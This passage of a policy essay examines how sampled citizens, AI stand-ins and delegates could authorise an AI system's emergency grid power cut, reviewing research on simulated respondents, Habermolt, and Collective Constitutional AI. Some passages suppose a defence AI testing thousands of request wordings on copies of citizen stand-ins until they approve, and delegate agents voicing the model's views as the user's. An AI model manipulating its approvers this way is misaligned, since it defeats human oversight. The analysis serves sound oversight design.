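In the Dutch experiments, by contrast, losers thought a forum with the final say was fairer than the council, but they were judging one local decision that the forum had already made. They might still have refused to give such forums general power over their municipality. A live vote needs the public to support a law that gives sampled citizens binding power, and then to accept their decisions. The evidence for acceptance after a decision is better than the evidence for support beforehand.

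### When AI takes part

For *Artificial Intelligence for Political Decision-Making in the European Union* (2020), Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich had 572 respondents read about EU decisions made by politicians, by an AI system, or by both together. Respondents tended to see decisions by AI alone as illegitimate. They rated the quality of the process and results about as highly for joint decisions as for decisions by politicians alone, but thought politicians alone gave citizens more of a say. This suggests that people mind AI much less when humans stay involved, but the study did not test whether involving sampled citizens would work as well as involving politicians.

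Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Collective Decisions*, examined whether AI can help people on the losing side accept a decision. Their 181 American participants voted on three proposals about work, including a $30-an-hour minimum wage. Beforehand, about half had spoken with an AI interviewer for 45 minutes about their lives and opinions. About half also saw a chart of interviewed participants, arranged by how strongly an AI model predicted they would support the proposal. Viewers could click on people in the chart to hear them describe their experiences. Every participant then learned that all three decisions had gone against them.

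The chart raised trust in the decisions by 0.71 standard deviations, a large effect, and understanding of how they came about by 0.77. Willingness to abide by the decisions rose by only 0.34, just short of statistical significance. Hearing from the other side therefore seems to have made it easier for participants to accept losing, even though their own opinions on the proposals hardly changed.

The interview made people feel more heard, but it did not clearly raise trust. It also weakened the chart's effect on trust, which was only about 0.18 standard deviations among people who had given an interview. Fulay and colleagues suggest that these participants felt more invested and so reacted more strongly to losing. Each group had fewer than 50 people, so the evidence is tentative, but it suggests that consulting people may not always make them easier to satisfy.

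The researchers staged the results that participants saw. They chose which interviewees to display so that the chart matched the announced outcome, which meant that supporters of a proposal saw a crowd that mostly opposed it and opponents saw the reverse. Some participants suspected that the percentages "were not real", until hearing their own recording in the chart reassured them. This was a reasonable way to study how people react to losing, but it also shows that perceived legitimacy can differ greatly from normative legitimacy, because the chart increased people's trust in majorities that the researchers had arranged. A grid operator could do the same with moving interviews and a well-designed app, and high ratings from residents would not show that anyone had given the operator the right to cut their power.

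A panel that stayed within a narrow law would keep its authority even if survey respondents rated it poorly, but a law that most people resent is unlikely to last.

### What a vignette cannot show

Reading about a loss is much easier than suffering one. The respondents in Ireland gave up nothing when the imaginary basic income failed, and a person who accepts a power cut in a questionnaire may feel differently when it stops a relative's ventilator. The lockdown experiment concerned a real hardship, but it measured only what people said they would do. Its news item also left out the political argument that would surround a real decision, when opposition parties and newspapers might spend weeks attacking the citizens who had voted.

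Some evidence comes from decisions with real consequences. In two of the Swedish experiments in *Process vs. Outcome*, high-school classes received an average of about $290 each to donate to Doctors Without Borders or spend on a party. Pupils again rated participatory procedures as fairer. Marien and Kern (2018) found that after a contested local referendum in Belgium, political support rose among the winners and did not fall significantly among the losers. But the rise had little to do with whether people had taken part or thought the process fair. Winning may matter more in real politics than in vignettes. The people affected in both cases could also vote, unlike 399,000 of the district's residents.

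None of these experiments tested a live vote on an action proposed by an AI system. An experiment on this could describe the same six-hour power cut to every respondent and vary who had approved it: an engineer, an AI system acting alone under rules passed by parliament, 1,000 residents contacted without warning, or a briefed on-call panel. The story would also vary whether the respondent lived in the district and whether the alarm turned out to be false. The false alarm matters most, because a procedure that people accept only when it succeeds gives little protection to anyone who has to use it.

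For a 90 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, researchers would need about 525 people for each of the four procedures, or 2,100 in total. Testing whether a false alarm changes that difference by 0.2 standard deviations would take about four times as many. The experiment should also include a version in which the citizens refuse and the region then loses power, since people might forgive an engineer for that mistake more easily than they would forgive their neighbours.

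A field trial would be more convincing. Utilities already switch off power for planned maintenance, usually with notice and for a few hours. In randomly chosen districts, a panel of residents could have five minutes to choose between two safe time slots, while engineers chose the slot in the other districts. Researchers could then survey residents who were not on the panel and count complaints to the utility. The stakes would be far lower than in an attack on the grid, but people would be judging a real power cut that their neighbours had helped to schedule.

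## AI systems that answer in place of sampled citizens

Citizens on a panel need several minutes to find their phones, read a briefing and vote. One way to meet a twelve-minute deadline is to let language models, which need only seconds, answer for them. An AI stand-in is a model that predicts what a citizen or group of citizens would say, or argues as they would. In the grid example, a thousand stand-ins could read the request, exchange arguments and vote before most human panel members had unlocked their phones.

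### From recorded deliberations to simulated ones

Jan Leike made an early proposal in *A Proposal for Importing Society's Values* (2023). He led alignment research at OpenAI at the time, but stressed that the idea was not necessarily the company's view. He noted that people already ask chatbots questions that involve values, such as questions about abortion, and that later systems might help decide which drugs are safe to approve. He suggested recording citizens as they deliberate on such questions and training a model on the recordings. The model could then simulate a deliberation on a question that no group had discussed.

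Leike saw this as a step towards "coherent extrapolated volition", Eliezer Yudkowsky's idea that a powerful AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought for longer. A simulation of what people would want after deliberating is hard to check. Researchers can test a predicted poll result by running the poll, but to test a simulated deliberation they would have to bring people together to deliberate, which the simulation was meant to avoid.

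*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) describes AI stand-ins for 1,052 Americans. An AI interviewer spoke with each person for about two hours about their life and opinions. The researchers gave each transcript to a language model, told it to imitate that person, and asked both the person and the model the same questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey.

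When participants took the survey again two weeks later, they repeated 79.5 per cent of their own answers. In the original version of the study, the stand-ins matched people's answers 85 per cent as often as people repeated their own. In a later version with a newer model, the stand-ins matched 69.4 per cent of people's answers, or 72.8 per cent if they also had the person's answers to other survey questions. Always guessing the most common answer would have matched 59.3 per cent. With the two-hour interview alone, the stand-ins' score was therefore about halfway between that baseline and people's own consistency.

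### Mediators, forecasters and delegates

Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented the Habermas Machine in 2024. Unlike a stand-in, it mediates between people who take part themselves. Each member of a small group writes an opinion, and the system drafts several statements the group might share. It predicts how each member would rank the drafts and puts forward those likely to win the most support. The members then criticise the leading draft, and the system revises it. *Agora* (2026) notes that participants often preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators, partly because they were clearer. In an earlier DeepMind project, described in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues trained a model for a similar task.

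The Habermas Machine makes predictions about people, but those people are present and can reject the result. It can't meet the twelve-minute deadline because they all still have to read and write.

Park and colleagues' stand-ins are forecasters. They predict what people would answer, and those people need not know that the stand-ins exist. Leike's simulation would also be a forecaster, but it would predict a whole group's deliberation. A delegate takes part in a decision on behalf of somebody who appointed it. The same model with the same interview transcript could do either job. It becomes a delegate when a person has asked it to act, can see what it did and can stop it.

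### How Habermolt represents its users

*HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of delegates in public use. It describes Habermolt, a website where AI agents deliberate for their users. Each agent interviews its user and records what seems worth remembering in a free-text memory. At intervals the user has chosen, the agent looks through the open deliberations, joins those it judges it knows enough about, and writes a short opinion in the user's name. Users can also send their agent to a particular deliberation, and the agent first interviews them about the topic.

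Each agent can read the others' opinions, propose a statement for the whole group to adopt, and rank all the proposed statements, but the agents don't converse. The platform picks a winner with the Schulze method, which compares every pair of statements by how many agents prefer one to the other, and resolves circular results in favour of the stronger majorities. If an agent proposes a new statement, the platform places it in the middle of everyone else's ranking until their agents reconsider. The group's position can therefore change without any of its human members taking part.

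Users can edit anything their agent has written, including its memory. Once a week, the platform emails them the recent agent action that another model rated most likely to misrepresent them.

When Low and colleagues wrote their account, the site had hosted 140 deliberations with 159 agents and 2,404 opinions. To see whether the agents expressed distinct views, the researchers measured the similarity of opinions within each deliberation, using a score that approaches 1 as texts become more alike. Opinions written from memory averaged 0.745, compared with 0.649 when the agent had first interviewed its user on the topic. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions written from memory began with "Technical safety governance is". Longer memories didn't make opinions more distinct, and agents with more information about their users wrote opinions that were slightly more alike.

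Only 33 opinions followed a topic interview, and users who complete one may have unusual views. Similarity is also an indirect measure, since people sometimes do agree. But the pattern suggests that an agent without specific instructions tends to express the model's usual view of a topic and attribute it to the user.

Low and colleagues also compared Habermolt's method of reaching a group statement with nine others in ten deliberations. Two AI judges read each agent's profile and predicted whether the agent would prefer each method's statement to one that a single model had written from all the opinions. Habermolt's statement won 62 per cent of the clear verdicts from one judge and 93 per cent from the other. A statement from a single model told to be specific won 26 per cent with the first judge and 87 per cent with the second. The two judges' results differ too much to be a good substitute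 for asking the users.

Only eight of the 91 people whose agents had submitted an opinion through the site had ever revised one. Some of the others may have been satisfied with the opinions, but many probably never looked at them. Correcting an agent's memory changes only what it does next, so users have to find and fix earlier misstatements one by one, which takes longer the more the agent has done.

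### What people think of their delegates

In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) asked 746 Americans to try three ways of dividing an AI safety budget among four priorities. The participants argued with four AI agents directly, had an agent interview them and argue for them, and gave their views to a single model that decided alone. Average satisfaction was 7.6 out of 10 for arguing directly, 6.9 for the agent that argued for them and 6.1 for the single model. Participants rated the first two about equally fair.

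Participants generally thought their agent had represented them accurately, although one felt "steamrolled". They split evenly when asked to compare a delegate with a discussion among humans, which they had not tried. These results favor delegates more than Habermolt's do, but each participant had just given an interview on the topic and had nothing to lose from a bad budget.

The same team also ran 5,947 discussions in which agents represented imaginary people. Agents had more influence over the final budget if they spoke later or if their instructions told them to write longer messages or be less cooperative. Of the five underlying models, Anthropic's Claude gave agents the most influence and Mistral's gave them the least. In an ordinary ballot, such differences between voters don't change how much each vote counts. A vote on a power cut could avoid the problem by giving each delegate one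 vote and no discussion, but it would lose whatever the discussion was supposed to add.

In an earlier version of the experiment, the agents wrote policies for governing groups of AI agents, and every discussion ended at the first opportunity because they already agreed. The researchers got lasting disagreement only after they switched to budgets, where giving more to one priority leaves less for another. A request to cut off 400,000 people should not pass just because the AI delegates tend to agree.

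### How accurate the forecasts are

AI forecasts of how large groups would answer can be quite accurate. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) compared simulated answers with real survey results. On new questions, the general-purpose model Claude Opus 5.5 put an average of 3.3 per cent of answers in the wrong category. A random sample of about 145 people would have a similar average error on a yes-or-no question that divides opinion evenly. An operator with no time to run a poll might find such a forecast useful.

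Individuals are harder to predict. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, built AI stand-ins from people's answers to more than 500 questions, then ran 19 new studies on both the people and their stand-ins. The average correlation between a person's answers and the stand-in's was 0.20, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. Stand-ins built from all those answers were no more accurate, on average, than stand-ins built from 14 basic facts such as age, income and party, though their correlation was slightly higher.

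The stand-ins' average answer to each question was also off by about a third of a standard deviation, roughly the error Peng and colleagues would expect from asking ten people. Adding more stand-ins would not fix this, just as a larger sample does not fix non-response bias.

Another common fault is that simulated opinions vary too little. Suppose 60 per cent of residents would approve the power cut and nothing in the data shows which ones. The best guess for each resident is then "approve". A model that guesses this for all 400,000 residents is right about 60 per cent of them, but its results show unanimous approval. Designers can ask for probabilities instead of single guesses, but the probabilities still have to be accurate.

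Bafna, MacComas and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, show how large this error can be. In July 2026 they publicly registered a model's predictions for 22 new questions in a Baltimore survey before anyone had answered them, so the model could not have memorised the results. The model predicted fairly well which questions would get high or low average answers, but it got the spread of answers wrong on 20 of the 22. For example, it predicted that 85 per cent of residents walked a few times a week, when 16 per cent did.

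The model was GPT-4.1, which is now old, but newer models are not always better. Park and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5.5 understated the variety of people's answers more than the older GPT-4o did when both were given only demographic facts.

Errors also tend to be larger for minorities. The Pew Research Center study *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026) found that stand-ins estimated the public mood poorly and were especially unreliable for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026) reports that they also exaggerated differences between groups. Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* reports that estimates of Donald Trump's approval were about four points off overall, but errors reached 30 points in small subgroups. Verasight has an interest in this result because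 it sells surveys of real people, but Pew's findings are consistent with it.

In Baltimore, the simulated residents scored 0.02 for fear of deportation on a scale from 0 to 1, while real residents scored 0.16. The model almost entirely missed a worry that matters greatly to the people who have it. Giving a model more information about people can narrow such gaps. In Park and colleagues' study, accuracy differed by 7.9 points between the best- and worst-predicted ideological groups when the model was given only demographic facts, and by 5.2 points when it was given interviews and survey answers.

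Stand-ins also produce opinions on matters that people have never considered. Bafna and colleagues' model predicted that 4 per cent of residents would know nothing about Homeland, a Baltimore neighbourhood, but 56 per cent said they knew nothing about it. More than a third of South Korea's panel on nuclear reactors had no opinion before they deliberated, but stand-ins for those members would probably have produced one.

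Simulating a deliberation also requires predicting how opinions change. Wali and Tayyab (2026), in *Before You Poll with LLMs*, tested whether models can do this, using the briefings from America in One Room, the Deliberative Poll held in Dallas. Five models each answered the poll's questions as various participants, before and after reading the briefings. Real participants had become 0.21 points less hostile to the other party on a ten-point scale, but the participants simulated by GPT-5.1 became 0.50 points more hostile. Three other models overstated the improvement by a factor of five to seven, and the fifth model's answers hardly changed.

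This comparison is a little unfair to the models, because the human participants also spent a weekend talking to one another. But when Wali and Tayyab replaced the briefing with articles on subjects such as the history of pasta, the stand-ins from both models they tested became 0.75 points less hostile, a change that the briefing's arguments could not have caused.

### Ordinary questions and rare emergencies

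A good average score says very little about how stand-ins would handle an alarm. Suppose they predict 90 per cent of answers to everyday questions correctly but do no better than a coin toss on power cuts. If one test question in a thousand is about a power cut, their overall accuracy is

0.999 × 90 + 0.001 × 50 = 89.96 per cent.

A buyer told that such a system was "90 per cent accurate" would have no reason to worry. Even a test that covered only power cuts could miss the most serious errors. If 2,000 of the district's 400,000 residents depend on medical devices, stand-ins that were wrong about all of them and right about everyone else would still be 99.5 per cent accurate.

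Testing these systems on emergencies is difficult because there are hardly any real people's answers to compare with theirs. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) cites a review in which only one of 53 studies had compared models with people on scenarios new to the models. Opinions can also change quickly after a disaster. *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026) compared models' answers with several years of survey responses from computer-security professionals and found that the simulated answers did not follow the real changes. If a patient died in a power cut last month, residents might now be much more cautious, while the models answering for them might still reflect earlier opinions.

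The best available test would be a rehearsal in which organisers give a briefed human panel and its AI stand-ins the same twenty invented alarms, some false and some with patients at risk, and compare the votes alarm by alarm. People might still answer differently in a real emergency, but a system that fails the rehearsal should not be used in one.

### A mandate or a forecast

Suppose a resident on a ventilator appoints an AI stand-in. She tells it to refuse any power cut unless a crew has reached her home, tests it on invented alarms, corrects two of its answers, and can dismiss it at any time. If it later refuses a real cut, it is carrying out her instructions, much like someone with a power of attorney. Shareholders already appoint proxies to vote for them, and *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (Fulay, Demir and colleagues, 2025) considers giving that job to AI.

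Delegates of this kind would also make a random sample unnecessary. If every resident appointed one, all 400,000 could vote within seconds, and nobody would have to rely on strangers who happened to resemble them. The residents would have given delegated consent to how their votes were cast. In one respect they would have more control than voters have over a member of parliament, who serves thousands of people and can usually be removed only at an election.

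In practice, residents might use that control very little, as Habermolt's users did. A resident who is asleep during a twelve-minute emergency also can't revoke their delegate in time. The appointment should therefore expire after, say, a year unless the resident renews it, and residents should have to check how the delegate answered a few sample alarms before renewing. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) reports that people in experiments found it hard to judge the quality of human delegates, and that delegation did worse than simple majority voting. The paper favours AI that helps citizens express themselves over AI that speaks for them.

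The clearer the resident's instructions are, the less she needs an AI system to carry them out. "Refuse unless a crew has reached my home" could be a box on a form, which ordinary software would apply without any risk of misunderstanding her. A language model is useful when an alarm raises a question she never addressed, such as whether to lose power so that a nearby hospital can keep it. But the model then has to guess her answer, which makes it a forecaster for that decision, even though she appointed it.

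A forecast from data alone gives at most hypothetical consent, however accurate it is. Slater's Landru, which makes policy from data on what everyone wants, would be the perfect version of such a forecaster. No country would cancel an election because a model had predicted every ballot correctly. Pew Research Center similarly holds that the point of polling is to ask real people, even if AI gets better at imitating them.

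Forecasts of public opinion can still have a legitimate use. Officials already guess what the public will tolerate, as the British government did before its first lockdown, and a tested model may be more accurate. A legislature could even forbid operators to cut the power unless a model forecast at least 60 per cent approval. The authority would then come from the legislature, and the forecast would be an instrument reading, like the voltage on a line. The legislature would need good evidence that the model is accurate.

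A seemingly modest use is to fill in for panel members who don't reply. Suppose 1,250 members are on duty and 500 answer, of whom 200 approve the cut and 300 refuse. If stand-ins vote for the other 750 and all approve, the result is

(200 + 750) / 1,250 = 76 per cent approval,

although most of the people who voted were against it. With a response rate this low, the stand-ins could approve a power cut without a single human vote.

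### When one company supplies both sides

The company that builds the grid's defence system might also offer to supply the stand-ins. It would gain from stand-ins that tend to approve, because each refusal would make its main product look less useful. *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?* (Shor, Kennedy and Austin, 2026) tested 18 models on policy questions and found that their answers depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. A company could therefore favour approval without openly rigging anything, by trying ten reasonable wordings and keeping the one with the fewest refusals. It might sincerely believe that this wording was also the most accurate, and outsiders would struggle to prove otherwise with so few real emergencies to compare against.

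Using related models for the defence system and the citizens' stand-ins creates a risk even if the company is honest. If the defence system mistakes routine maintenance for an attack, stand-ins with similar training may make the same mistake. If the defence system had access to copies of the stand-ins, it could also try thousands of versions of a request until it found one they approved. AI systems can already learn to persuade people, but the defence system could not test thousands of versions on a thousand citizens, who would remember the earlier requests.

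Residents could instead choose their stand-ins from several suppliers, none of which sells the defence system. That would remove the direct conflict of interest, but the stand-ins might still share errors. Habermolt lets users connect agents they run elsewhere, presumably on a wider range of models. The opinions of those agents had an average similarity of 0.747, as high as that of the other agents' opinions.

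An independent body should therefore keep checking the stand-ins against real people. After each vote, it could give the same briefing to a random sample of the residents they represented and ask how they would have voted, before telling them how their stand-ins had voted. Residents would by then know whether the power had gone out, which might affect their answers, so the checks should also include rehearsals. The contract should end if the stand-ins keep approving cuts that their own users would have refused.

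## Citizen authority before, during and after a fast decision

Most people who want citizens to help govern AI don't want them to vote during an emergency. *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, an August 2026 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, would have assemblies set values in advance, including how much risk society should accept and what officials may do in an emergency, and later review whether officials acted legitimately. Experts would work out what had gone wrong, because that takes speed and specialised knowledge and because sharing the details with an assembly could be dangerous. Officials would choose the response, within the limits the assembly had helped to set.

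In the grid example, citizens would decide months beforehand how far an operator may endanger patients to protect a region. Engineers would judge whether the intrusion was real, and the operator would cut the power or leave it on. This division is sensible, but it does not fully separate facts from values, because deciding how certain the engineers must be before a blackout is itself a value judgement.

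### Public rules made in advance

Landemore's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, also from August 2026, sets out a plan whose fastest tier would take months. In that tier, AI companies would use their chatbots to ask hundreds of millions of people what AI should do for them and what it should never do, and AI models would turn the answers into an interim draft. In a slower tier, people would deliberate with one another online, helped by AI facilitators. The slowest tier would be local and national citizens' assemblies, with referendums where possible, leading to a global assembly that could ratify, amend or replace the earlier drafts.

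Landemore concedes that a document based on input from chatbot users would have limited legitimacy, since they may not represent humanity. She replies that men wrote most early democratic constitutions without women, and that later generations corrected this without discarding the constitutions. That is a fair defence of a draft, which people can revise, but nobody can undo a blackout once it is over. Her plan is still useful for emergencies because it suggests letting a quick decision stand only until a slower, better process can replace it.

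*Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes giving citizens more direct power over AI constitutions, the documents of values and rules that developers train their models to follow. A council of 100 randomly chosen Americans would study AI for three months, serve for two years and select three constitutions. The candidates would come from AI companies, research groups and members of the public who gather 100,000 signatures. Certain federal contracts would require companies to train their models on one of the three. Frazier wants human deliberation to focus on matters that don't have to be settled in seconds.

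Other people would write the documents the council chose from, and experts in government and industry would prepare its training, so those people would have a lot of influence. But the contracts would give the council's choice more force than most assemblies' recommendations have had. An electricity regulator could copy the method by letting utilities buy only defence systems that apply a mandate citizens helped choose.

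According to Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, the ministry now holds an assembly for every category of AI risk and brings in the people harmed by AI systems in that category. An assembly on emergency power cuts would need to recruit the same way, because a random sample would include very few people who depend on medical devices at home.

In *From Clicks to Consensus*, Kyi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) propose "consent assemblies" for personal data, in which randomly chosen people would decide whether companies may use the data of everyone they represent, and on what conditions. Kyi and colleagues have in mind cases such as surveillance in public places, where nobody can ask each person at the time. A power cut is similar, and an assembly's conditions could protect residents well. But the word "consent" is misleading, because residents outside the assembly have not agreed to anything.

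### What became of the public's principles for Claude

In 2023, Anthropic worked with the Collective Intelligence Project on Collective Constitutional AI, an experiment that replaced the company's principles for training AI with principles from the public. Anthropic already trained its Claude models partly on a constitution, which is a set of written principles. In this method, a model compares possible answers against the principles, and its judgements guide further training.

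About 1,000 Americans, roughly representative of the population, used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own. They wrote more than 1,000 statements and cast about 38,000 votes. According to *C3AI* (2025), the organisers then used the votes to select statements, grouped and rewrote them by hand as principles, trained a model on those principles, and tested it.

In *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024), four people turned the public's input into principles: Saffron Huang and Divya Siddarth of the Collective Intelligence Project, and Liane Lovitt and Deep Ganguli of Anthropic. Somebody has to do this, because a thousand people's statements overlap and contradict one another. But editors can change a rule's meaning by rewording it, so a grid mandate should go back to the citizens for approval after the lawyers have finished editing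 it.

About half of the public's constitution overlapped with Anthropic's own. The public's version put more emphasis on balanced information and accessibility for people with disabilities. The model trained on it did about as well as the standard one on language and mathematics, and showed less bias in tests covering nine social characteristics. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) sees this as promising for more democratic ways of training AI, but warns that the majority's principles would govern everyone.

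That warning applies strongly to ventilator patients. Yet *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) reports that Anthropic used one of the public's clauses, about disability, to train a model it released. A majority that has time to think may therefore protect a minority, though one clause is weak evidence.

Anthropic has since asked for the public's views without giving it a say in the rules. Landemore reports that in 2025 an AI interviewer asked nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries how they used AI and what they hoped for from it. In January 2026 the company published a new constitution, which a small internal team had written with input from outside experts and from Claude itself. The earlier experiment had shown that rules drawn from the public need not make a model worse, but nothing obliged Anthropic to adopt them. A legislature would have to create such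 an obligation for a power over the grid.

*C3AI* also notes that researchers had not yet studied how closely a model follows individual principles in its constitution. A regulator would therefore have to test each clause of a grid mandate separately. If the mandate forbids a power cut until crews have left to reach patients, the regulator should stage alarms in which no crew has left and check whether the system still requests a cut.

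### How much power to hand over

Ovadya and colleagues propose a scale of how much power an organisation has given to a democratic process. At level 0 the organisation decides alone. At level 1 citizens advise it. At level 2 they write decisions that take effect unless the organisation amends or vetoes them by a procedure fixed beforehand, and at level 3 their decisions are binding. At level 4 a set condition, such as the planned release of a new model, automatically starts a binding process. At level 5 citizens also control when and how such processes run. Collective Constitutional AI moved Anthropic from level 0 to level 1, and a binding promise to adopt the results could have made it level 3.

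They see the strongest case for sharing power when a decision affects outsiders who can't reasonably avoid the effects, and when those effects are large enough to justify the effort. One of their examples is decisions by AI systems that help run utility-scale infrastructure, which closely matches the grid example.

A live vote would be at level 4, since an alarm would automatically start a binding vote. A mandate that an assembly drafted and parliament could amend would only be at level 2, but the assembly would have had months to learn and argue. The levels measure how much power has moved, and a high level doesn't make a process good. Meta's Oversight Board, for example, reaches level 4 when it rules on individual posts, although it wasn't designed to represent the public. Ovadya and colleagues therefore also assess whether participants are representative and informed, and whether they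 can deal with the issue in the time available. They warn that giving power to a weak process can bind an organisation to a bad decision.

### A fast executive guided by public opinion

*Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (Konya, Turan and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical government designed from scratch, for instance on Mars. Citizens would make laws directly, using software that collects proposals and finds those with broad support. They would also appoint and dismiss executives, who would take urgent decisions without consulting anyone. The executives would have a constantly updated record of public opinion to guide them, and the threat of dismissal would give them a reason to use it.

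The executives get their authority from their appointment, and the record gives them information. This avoids treating a forecast as consent. But the threat of dismissal is weak if citizens never learn what the executives did, so somebody still needs to investigate their actions.

Konya and colleagues also sketch how an AI agent could use such a record. Let *W*ⱼ be the public's support for outcome *j*, from −1 to 1, and let *y*ⱼ be how far an action would promote or prevent that outcome, on the same scale. One possible score for the action is

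Σ *W*ⱼ × *y*ⱼ,

and the agent picks the action with the highest score. Suppose the public's support for protecting patients at home is 0.9, and the power cut rates −0.8 on that outcome. Support for keeping the region's electricity on is 0.8, and the cut rates 0.8. The total is −0.72 + 0.64 = −0.08, so if waiting scores zero, the agent leaves the power on.

If "keep the region's water running" is added to the list, with support of 0.8 and a rating of 0.5, the total rises to 0.32 and the agent cuts the power, even though nobody's opinion has changed. But the water would stop only because the electricity had, so the longer list counts part of the same harm twice. Konya and colleagues offer the sum only as an example and don't claim to know the right way to combine people's preferences. A grid operator who used this sum would have to let the public inspect the list of outcomes as well as the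 scores.

### Citizens as overseers

In *Sortition as Anti-Corruption*, the political scientist Samuel Bagg argues that reformers are wrong to give citizens chosen by lot the job of making laws. Lawmaking, he says, is so open-ended that ordinary people would need years of training to do it independently, and whoever trained them could manipulate them. Oversight is much narrower, so a jury that reviews a particular decision against standards fixed in advance might need only days to prepare.

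Bagg's "citizen oversight juries" would sit for a few days or weeks. Service would be compulsory, which reduces the bias of relying on volunteers. Representatives of each side would present their case, and the jury would answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether officials had favoured a private interest at the public's expense. A complaint could trigger a review, or the law could require one for every decision above a certain size. The jury might overturn the decision or send it to judges, experts or legislators for further review.

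Like Guerrero, Bagg thinks powerful interests find it harder to capture people chosen by lot, and adds that jurors are less likely to share the blind spots of career officials. Neither advantage requires a jury that perfectly represents the public. Bagg notes that this typically takes thousands of people, whereas even a small jury can obstruct corruption.

After the New Orleans power cut, an oversight jury could have heard evidence from both sides on Davante Lewis's complaint about favouritism towards industry. But a jury that looked only for favouritism would clear an operator who had blacked out a district in good faith because of a false alarm. A review of emergency power cuts should also check whether the operator followed the mandate and whether the alarm system performed as well as its supplier promised.

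A live vote meets some of Bagg's conditions, since it puts a yes-or-no question to people with no career at stake. But it can't give them the hearing, with advocates on both sides, that protects jurors from whoever supplies the facts.

*Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), by Landemore and Tang, considers citizens as witnesses. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI agreed that companies should slow the pace of AI development, but each company and each government fears that rivals will carry on. Landemore and Tang compare this to the stag hunt from game theory. The hunters will catch a stag if they all stay at their posts, but it will escape if one leaves to chase a hare, so they stay only if they trust one another to stay.

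Trust of this kind requires verification and a witness whom all the parties believe. Landemore and Tang doubt that evaluators hired by AI companies and using the companies' own risk thresholds could reassure a rival government. They propose a citizens' assembly that would reflect humanity's diversity and be independent of both AI companies and national governments. Its members would still need technical experts to find out what the companies were doing. In the grid example, the residents, the utility and the AI supplier may similarly distrust one another. A citizens' panel could choose the experts who examine the alarm records and watch them work, without having to vote during an emergency.

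### Four designs for the grid example

Suppose the legislature wants to settle, before any alarm, who will decide whether the AI system may black out the district. It could choose a live vote, an advance mandate with later review, an elected official, or a mixed design in which citizens can only veto or end a power cut.

For the live vote, the legislature creates an on-call panel with the power to approve or refuse. The panel must do all its work within twelve minutes.

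| Minutes | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0–1 | The AI system files its request. Software checks it against the law, fills in the briefing template and adds a separate monitor's estimate. |
| 1–5 | Phones ring, and members confirm their identity. |
| 5–9 | Members read the case for the cut and the case against it. |
| 9–11 | Members vote. |
| 11–12 | Software counts the votes and sends the result to the control room. |

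Members who pick up their phones early can start reading at once, while the last to arrive have four minutes to read. If the phone network delays the alerts by two minutes, the last arrivals have only two. The engineers must also have prepared the switching beforehand, as the delays in New Orleans showed. Crews going to help patients can't wait for the result and would have to set off in the first minute, knowing that the panel might refuse.

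With an advance mandate, nobody votes during the alarm. A citizens' assembly helps to draft the conditions, the legislature enacts them, and the operator may cut the power if they hold. The conditions can require better information than any panel could produce in twelve minutes. Suppose a separate monitor confirms 90 per cent of real attacks and wrongly confirms 10 per cent of false alarms, and its errors are unrelated to the AI system's. If it confirms the alarm, the chance that the attack is real rises from 80 per cent to

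(0.8 × 0.9) / (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1) = 97 per cent.

If the monitor does not confirm the intrusion, the chance that the intrusion is real falls to 31 per cent. A cut then does less harm on average than waiting only if a real intrusion would do more than about 3.2 times as much harm as the cut. After a confirmation, that threshold is 1.03 times the harm of the cut. The mandate could forbid cuts without the monitor's confirmation.

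A jury of the kind Bagg describes would review every cut that affected more than, say, 10,000 people. Its verdict would need consequences, such as compensation for residents or suspension of the AI system's right to make requests. The main weakness of this design is that, in an emergency the mandate's drafters did not foresee, no citizen can stop a cut that meets the conditions but is plainly foolish.

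An elected official could stop the power cut. A governor reached within two minutes would have several more to question the engineers and, unlike a panel, could order a smaller cut or add a condition about patients. The governor has representative consent, and can later be cross-examined and voted out. But the governor may be asleep or on a plane, and the deputy who answers may be an unelected civil servant. Some grids cross state borders, so it may be unclear which governor should decide. Residents of the affected district could hardly vote out an official whom everyone else on the grid supported.

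The mixed design starts from the mandate. The operator prepares the cut, and the system alerts the panel at once. If enough members refuse before the deadline, the cut does not happen. Otherwise it goes ahead, and the panel can end it later.

The power to end a cut is worth more than the veto, because people learn so much in the first hour. Suppose the engineers recognise a false alarm within an hour nine times out of ten, and the panel then restores the power immediately. A fixed six-hour cut inflicts an average of 0.2 × 6 = 1.2 hours of needless blackout per alarm. With the panel, the average is

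0.2 × (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 6) = 0.3 hours.

An honest operator could achieve the same without a panel. But an operator who has just cut power to 400,000 people may be slow to admit a mistake, and panel members have no such reason to delay.

The legislature would have to grant the power to veto as explicitly as the power to approve. Although a veto only stops someone from acting, in this case it would leave everyone the grid serves exposed to an attack that is probably real.

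| | Live vote | Advance mandate and review | Elected official | Mixed design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior authorization | A law that creates the panel | A law that fixes the conditions | An election, and a law granting the power | A law that fixes the conditions and creates the panel |
| Information | A briefing of about four minutes | Months for the rules, sensor data for the alarm | A few minutes of questions to engineers | A short briefing, then an hour or more of new evidence |
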